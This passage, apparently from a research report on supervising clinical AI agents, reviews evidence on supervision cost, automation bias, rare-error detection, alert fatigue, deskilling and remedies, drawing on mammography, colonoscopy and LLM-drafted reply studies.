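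This form of supervision saves no labour. Each patient needed a physician for the chat and then a clinician for the visit. Even if AMIE had replaced the visit, the supervising physician would have been busy for the whole chat. Supervisors also had to help patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing. Older patients often had long chats because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list.

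Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive" and reasonably defend it as a gold standard for a first test on patients. The supervisors described the chats as largely self-sustaining, so one physician might be able to watch several at once, but the researchers did not test this.

In interviews, the clinicians who saw the patients afterwards said that patients arrived better prepared and that more of the visit could go to checking information and discussing treatment. But some found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they then had to go over the same patient more than once. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary.

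### What no stops in 100 chats can show

A clean record over 100 chats does not mean that the true rate of stops is zero. If each chat has a chance p of needing a stop, the chance that 100 chats in a row need none is (1 − p)^100. At p = 1% that chance is 37%, so a system that needs stopping once in every hundred chats would often pass such a test. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

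(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 2.95%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It gives an upper limit of about 3/n after n cases without an event, or 3% for 100 chats. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stops, and the study's results are consistent with any number from zero to 43.

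The calculation assumes that the chats are independent and that later patients and later versions of the system are like those in the study. After 50 encounters, the team replaced the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each version therefore has a clean record of only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one alone is about 6%.

The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two people had to leave the study when they turned out, during the chat, to want to discuss one of these topics. In ordinary use the agent would have to deal with such patients. All the patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system or arguing with it.

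The 3% limit is on how often supervisors stop a chat, not on how often a chat is dangerous. If the supervisors would have recognised only half of the chats that deserved a stop, the limit for such chats is about 6%.

Lower limits require much more physician time. Ruling out a stop rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 chats without a stop. At half an hour of physician time per chat, that is 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks. A single stop among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. Any pilot that plans to withdraw physicians in stages, as Utah's does, has to spend physician hours gathering evidence before it can save any.

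### Fewer readings in breast screening

The strongest evidence that software can safely reduce checking comes from mammography. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that each one gets a second opinion. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images from examinations that scored 8 or higher.

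Transpara only determines how many radiologists read each exam. A radiologist still makes every decision to clear or recall a patient, so Transpara is not an agent in the sense used here.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the earlier round did not detect them.

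| | With the program | Two radiologists, no program |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The 83 additional recalls created some work elsewhere, but they correspond to 76 more cancers and only seven more false alarms. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed, although radiologists might have sent more doubtful cases to them once they were reading alone.

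Interval cancers are the more important test because they show whether dropping the second reader caused more cancers to be missed. The interval cancer rate with the program was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as unacceptable, but it doesn't prove a decrease. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

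The 44.2% figure measures readings, not hours. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not measure the time saved but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour. At that speed, the full trial saved about 970 hours.

A radiologist who reads alone and has to consider the program's marks may well take longer over each image. But the average reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving, so even without measurements of reading time, it is very likely that some time is saved.

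Much of the remaining reading finds few cancers. In the interim analysis, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, that is roughly 100 hours of reading per cancer. Among examinations with a score of 10, one in 14 showed cancer. A person read every image in MASAI, so the trial gives no direct evidence about leaving the low-score group unread, an option that will tempt health services short of radiologists.

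The result may also depend on the radiologists and the equipment. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, most had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the trial used one make of mammography machine. Even so, MASAI answers a question that the AMIE studies leave open, because it randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to more or less human checking and followed them long enough to count the cancers that either system had missed.

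### Reading what the software wrote

Since 2023, many clinicians have had access to language models that draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician reads the draft, then edits it or starts again, which is a small-scale form of prior approval. Replying to a message is a smaller job than a consultation, and hospitals can time it through their record systems. A study can easily overstate the time saved if it measures only the writing and not the reading of the draft.

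*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) compared physicians with and without GPT-4 drafts across 10,679 replies. In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, while median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60, then rose to 65. Adding the two medians, which gives only a rough total, yields 96 seconds both before the drafts and in the last period. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the study found a significant rise in reading time, no change in reply time and significantly longer replies. Patients therefore received longer replies, while physicians spent about the same total time on them.

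*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) separates the time before a clinician acts on a message from the time spent writing. The table gives medians in seconds.

| How the clinician replied | Before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Used the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Opened the draft but discarded nearly all of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

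Clinicians who used the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more beforehand, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. Median total time was longest when clinicians discarded the draft, but that difference was not significant either. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed in difficulty.

These drafts came from models that are now old, and newer ones write better. In October 2026, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians compare drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, the drafts built into the Epic record system averaged 2.38, while drafts from two other systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46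 and 1.41. The study did not time the editing. Better drafts should shorten editing, but they shorten reading much less, because a physician still has to read a draft to know whether it needs changes.

Checking saves more time when the clinician would otherwise have to write a whole document. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covered 68 visits to an orthopaedic office, editing an AI-written note took 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for a note the physician produced. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included review and editing time, and found that documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies, and their distribution suggests that small studies that found no saving may be missing from the literature. A reduction is likely, but its size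 in a given clinic is hard to predict.

When software writes the documentation, most of the time goes to checking it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* measured how long it took to produce the notes that nurses in Taiwan pass to the next shift. At the hospital used as the reference, the model generated a note in 15 seconds, and the nurse then spent 101 seconds reviewing, revising and confirming it. A model twice as fast would save seven or eight seconds out of 116. To save much more, the hospital would have to make notes easier to check or let nurses check less, but checking less would give up some of the protection that review provides.

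### Savings that people expect or feel

Clinicians' impressions of how much time they save often differ from the measurements. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024), another trial of drafted replies, clinicians spent an average of 12 seconds longer on each reply, a change well within chance variation. The spread of results among the 138 clinicians makes an average saving of more than about six seconds per reply unlikely. Yet their score on a task-load questionnaire fell from 61 to 47, according to *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*, and they believed they had saved time. On average, clinicians used a draft for only about 20% of their replies during the five weeks, which would have diluted any saving.

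*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that drafted replies saved time inconsistently, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if both take 150 seconds, and that matters because exhausted physicians leave the profession. But a lower task-load score isn't enough for a hospital that plans to give each physician more patients, because that requires saving time.

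Much less evidence exists for agents that act across a whole workflow, and some of it is forecasts. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 about software that plans and carries out clinical and administrative tasks by itself. One theme the researchers drew from the interviews was that "automation redistributes rather than removes work". Participants expected less routine paperwork and better coordination, but also more monitoring, more verification and more exceptions to handle.

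The drafted replies support that forecast on a small scale, since physicians with drafts wrote less and read more. MASAI is evidence against it, because the number of readings fell by almost half and consensus meetings did not increase to offset the drop. We can't tell from the interviews which pattern agents will follow, because the participants were volunteers and were mostly describing systems they expected to use in future.

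Measured time savings can be smaller than users' reports suggest. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a tool that condenses a patient's earlier notes before a visit. Most of the clinicians who used it reported that it saved time. For the 17 clinicians with complete records, the average time spent reviewing the chart fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a saving of six minutes over a day of 20 visits. There was no control group, so some of that drop may have had other causes.

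## How reliably supervisors catch errors

A physician can read an agent's entire note and still miss a mistake in it. The clinic example assumed that supervisors miss 30% of the errors that reach them. In experiments with faulty advice, the share of errors missed has ranged from about a quarter to four-fifths.

Psychologists described most of the reasons supervisors miss errors long before clinical AI existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person has to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which Bainbridge thought impossible for more than about half an hour. When the machine fails, the person needs skills they have had no chance to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the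 most operator training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. Participants who had relied on the system took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. This loss of understanding was smaller for those who had kept more control, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the change from doing the task to watching it.

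According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, automation bias, too, was first noticed in aviation. It is now the failure medical researchers have measured most often.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they thought came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The last column combines the two accuracy figures, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong suggestions among those 40.

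| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Estimated errors over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms. Only the most experienced group did better, because all three groups also rejected some correct suggestions. Physicians similarly made good output worse when they edited g-AMIE's notes.

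The researchers chose the error rate of 12 in 40, so the totals don't apply to a real clinic. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so the study can't show how many they would have rated wrongly on their own.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial program's marks on the images. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader recognised 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the program. Eye tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when using the program (0.44 compared with 0.47).

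The set also included 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the program and 21% without it. They seem to have dismissed wrong marks fairly easily but to have taken a missing mark as reassurance. The study was small and the session with the program always came second, so something else may have changed between sessions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 with none.

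When an agent can ask for help, its supervisor may take the absence of a query as a sign that all is well, and so look least closely at the errors the agent fails to notice. No one has yet shown this effect with a clinical agent or a care robot, but the mammography result makes it plausible.

Other experiments have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites one with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below the level reached without recommendations. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

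Advice can also change how sure people are without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents said they revised their first assessment after seeing the AI's. When they had changed only their confidence, they usually said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they had changed the rating, about as many gave that reason as said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked.

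### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's explanation of a wrong answer can be as fluent as its explanation of a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

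Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The 76.1% is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with faulty advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it was right on only about 62% of the faulty ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares faulty advice only with sound advice. As expected, physicians did worse with faulty advice, and the training did not stop them from following it.

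Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used errors that GPT-4 had made by itself. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms. When the answer was wrong, the share of radiologists who gave the same diagnosis depended heavily on the form:

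- 25% to 31% when GPT-4 named a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- 30% when it set out its reasoning step by step
- 63% to 80% when it listed five possible diagnoses, counting only agreement with the first on the list.

The list of alternatives may have made GPT-4's first choice look as though it had already been weighed against them, even though doctors learn to make such lists because they are meant to encourage doubt. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, so automation bias doesn't account for all of their agreement with GPT-4.

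Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by specialists who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This test could detect a general change in the notes, but it would not reveal a doctor who accepted one serious error in a hundred reports.

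### When errors are rare

The experiments above included an error in every second or third case. A good agent may make an error in only one case in a hundred, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers.

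When an agent improves, its supervisor can miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose one agent errs in 5% of 10,000 cases and its supervisor misses 12% of the errors, so 60 reach patients. A better agent errs in 1% of cases, but its supervisor misses 30% of the errors, so 30 reach patients. The better agent is still worth having in this example, but it makes 80% fewer errors and only halves the number that reach patients.

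Rarity and tiredness are different causes of missed errors. If attention faded over a session, mammogram readers would miss more cancers towards the end of a batch. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested a remedy for this in England in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016). They randomised batches from nearly 1.2 million women so that the second reader went through some batches in the opposite order to the first, which would make the two readers' lapses fall on different women. Changing the order made no difference to the number of cancers they found. Bainbridge's half-hour limit may therefore apply less to professionals who judge one image after another than to someone watching a quiet control panel, which is closer to watching a robot that hardly ever fails.

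### Alerts that people stop reading

Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006).

Clinicians are often right to override an alert. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined some 157,000 alerts about outpatient prescriptions. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. By that estimate, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts. A hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether its staff are careless or its software raises too many pointless alerts.

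*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why clinicians disregard alerts. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The study found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians did not grow used to a newly introduced alert over time. They seem to have learned which reminders carried no new information, rather than becoming exhausted as the term "alert fatigue" suggests.

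The finding also applies to an agent's queries. Participants in Hoque and colleagues' study complained about a robot that kept asking for help in nearly identical situations. An agent that reuses an answer in similar cases may keep its supervisor's attention better than one that only asks less often.

### Taking over in the middle

A supervisor who takes control has to work out what the agent was doing, what has gone wrong and what to do next, possibly within seconds. Most measurements of how long this takes come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car to resume control when nothing was urgent. Participants took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were typically slower if they had been reading.

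These times don't carry over to a robot that lifts patients, since the controls, the dangers and the people are different, but their wide range probably still matters. A robot that can hold a patient safely for ten seconds would be safe with the typical driver in that study but not with the slowest.

There is little direct evidence from care robotics. Olatunji and colleagues did not measure how well participants understood the situation when they took back steering from the robot. In the study by Genua and colleagues, remote operators handled known kinds of failure while the nursing robot stood still, and neither study required anyone to rescue a moving patient.

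A supervisor who takes over from clinical software usually enters a conversation or treatment plan partway through. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, supervisors had followed every chat from the start, so the study can't show how well a physician covering twenty chats would respond to an alarm from one of them.

### Colonoscopy without the software

Skill loss matters most when the software is unavailable or wrong, because the supervisor then has to do the work alone. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for skill loss at four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using a program that highlights polyps. The program was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations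 in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In the roughly three months before the program was introduced, 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the program, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years in practice.

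The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the drop, but they could not adjust for how busy or hurried the doctors were, and they had no data on how long bowel inspections took.

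Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the program was switched on, also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If they had merely come to depend on the program, their detection rate should not have fallen when they used it. Something may therefore have affected all the examinations, such as the larger caseload or the different patients. But Budzyń and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that trials may have overstated the benefit of such programs by comparing them with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

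Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without the program. That would be a change in attention, which might recover faster than a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so the effect on patients is uncertain too.

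By contrast, the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection when doctors worked without the program. It followed one centre for three years, with the program installed in half of the examination rooms, and included 2,356 examinations without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the program was introduced improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the program were on the research team and that the study included no beginners, whose skills are most at risk.

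*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the same Japanese data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more large adenomas, in the rooms without the program. The letter suggests that the program may distract doctors with tiny growths. If so, the harm occurs while the software is running and does not come from lost skill. The study was not randomised, so the rooms may have received different kinds of patients despite the matching.

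Aviation research shows more clearly which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, a physician who supervises an agent would be more at risk of losing the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis than the ability to examine a patient. Nobody has tested this inference on physicians who supervise autonomous agents.

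### Too much work and too little

The share of errors a supervisor misses, m, varies with the supervisor's other work and the consistency of the machine's performance. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch an automated engine monitor while they also steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation. People detected 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both conditions. The combination of other work and steady performance thus led people to rely more on the machine.

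The evidence on heavy workload in clinics is mostly indirect. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) found that radiologists' errors were associated with longer and busier shifts, but Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload on whether clinicians accepted reminders. Neither study involved an autonomous agent.

Cutting the number of queries relieves overload but can hurt in other ways. The supervisor has been away from the task for longer when a call comes, and the agent handles more errors alone. Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases and its developers can choose among three settings:

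| Share of errors referred (f) | Share of referred errors missed (m) | Cases that end in an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 45% | 2.4% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a moderate number of queries may be safest. Errors bypass the supervisor when the agent sends few queries, but a supervisor who receives many stops reading them carefully.

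The proportion of queries that contain errors also matters more than the number of queries. In the earlier clinic example, one case in 20 contained an error under prior approval, compared with about one in six under selective referral. If the mammography result applies to supervisors of agents, a supervisor who reads only the referred cases would miss a smaller share of the errors in them, because errors are more common there. Reducing the number of queries could have the opposite effect if the cases are poorly selected and nearly all of those left are free of errors.

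Participants in Hoque and colleagues' study got more done with three robots when the robots called for help than when the participants had to watch all three. This supports making fewer demands on supervisors' attention, at least over short sessions with frequent calls. The study didn't test remote operators who wait forty minutes for a call at three in the morning, and the only relevant evidence for that situation comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars.

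### Remedies and their tests

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep supervisors effective, but have tested few of them on people who supervise clinical AI.

| Remedy | Failure it targets | Strongest kind of test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Automation bias | Randomised trial with clinicians |
| Showing how uncertain the advice is | Automation bias | Randomised trial with clinicians |
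| Planting known errors | Missed rare errors | Laboratory experiments; hospital use for measurement only |
| Limiting caseload | Overload | Observational studies of errors and shifts |
| Regular unaided practice | Loss of awareness and skill | Simulator experiment |

Physicians in one trial did not score higher overall when they recorded their own judgement before seeing an AI's, although this order should protect them from being swayed by it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare the physician's reasoning with its own. Some physicians saw the AI's assessment first, and others wrote down their own before seeing it. Those who wrote their own first scored 82% overall, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference within chance variation. On the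 final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had been given the physician's answer and may have drifted towards it, so its list was not the independent second opinion it was meant to be. A clinic that adopts this remedy should keep the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own. The trial also used GPT-4's ordinary answers, which were usually right, which made deferring to them a good strategy. Recording one's own view first might help more when the advice is wrong, though the operators in the Copenhagen ultrasound trial decided first and still gave up some correct recommendations.

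Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a version of this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests, and saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

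This trial provides the best evidence for any remedy here, because the physicians faced real faults and the comparison was randomized. However, it can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the rating for each case. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than errors they would have made too. A general warning alone seems to have little effect. In a chest X-ray study cited by *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The EU's AI Act relies partly on a similar measure, making supervisors aware of automation bias.

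Explanations have had mixed results. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. The advantage disappeared in cases where its answers were equally good in every form. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, and about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision.

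Planting errors would keep them from becoming too rare and would provide a direct measure of m. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people searching images in a laboratory keep detecting rare targets afterwards. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant cases in its normal work, but they did so to measure misses, not to reduce them.

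To estimate reviewers' miss rate to within 10 percentage points when it is about 30%, a clinic needs about 80 planted errors, or 16,000 cases at one planted error per 200. The clinic also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient and that reviewers can't recognise the planted cases by their style.

The closest test of whether regular practice helps supervisors catch errors comes from flight simulation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated task to its human monitors for ten minutes, and the monitors were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether this works in medicine. Doctors in both Poland and Japan continued to do many examinations without the program, but unaided detection fell in Poland and held steady in Japan.

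The association between busy shifts and errors supports limiting physicians' caseloads, but it doesn't show whether a physician can safely check 10 renewals an hour or 40. A clinic could test this by planting errors on busy and quiet days and comparing the share that physicians catch.

### When people and software do better together

Supervision can still be useful. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes for Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2018), Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues had six pathologists search 70 slides of lymph nodes for spreading breast cancer, with and without software that highlighted suspicious areas. They reported that pathologists using the software were more accurate than either the pathologists or the software alone. The pathologists could easily check the highlighted areas by looking at the cells.

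Dividing the cases between software and a radiologist can also work. In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a scheme in which software classifies the mammograms for which its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Together they detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1 point more of the healthy women. The software handled about 63% of the cases. This scheme is supervisor-assisted autonomy as this report uses the term. The simulation used old images and assumed that radiologists would read the referred ones as they had before.

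A third method collects human and machine judgements separately and combines them at the end. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups did better than physicians alone or models alone, because physicians and models tend to make different mistakes. The physicians never saw the models' answers, so automation bias could not affect them. But the method needs a physician to diagnose each case from scratch, which loses most of the time an agent is supposed to save.

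Studies in practice also report gains, usually over people working alone. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which general radiologists with AI found cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes readers who became more accurate and paid more attention to suspicious areas. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share of patients who developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% to 0.11% after colonoscopy programs came into use. Other improvements in care may have contributed, but the result is hard to reconcile with a widespread and harmful loss of skill.

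A person and an AI working together can more easily outperform the person alone than outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than that baseline when the person was the better of the two and worse when the AI was. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision.

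Language models have moved diagnosis towards the second situation. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' performance, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Everett and colleagues designed their system to avoid that outcome and largely succeeded on the same cases. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the AI. The AI alone scored 87%, but its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's input, that input raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

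Written cases give the physician and the AI the same information, so these experiments probably underestimate what a supervisor who knows the patient can contribute. They better estimate the contribution of a remote reviewer who reads only what the agent has written.

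## Reducing human review in stages

The physicians who check Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah have never met the patients and rely mostly on information the software has gathered. The state and the company plan to remove most of this checking in three phases. The software would move from A2, where a clinician releases each order, to A3, where it sends orders itself within set limits. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presented the pilot under the motto "doctor, not device", which fits the first phase better than the last.

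### What the software may renew

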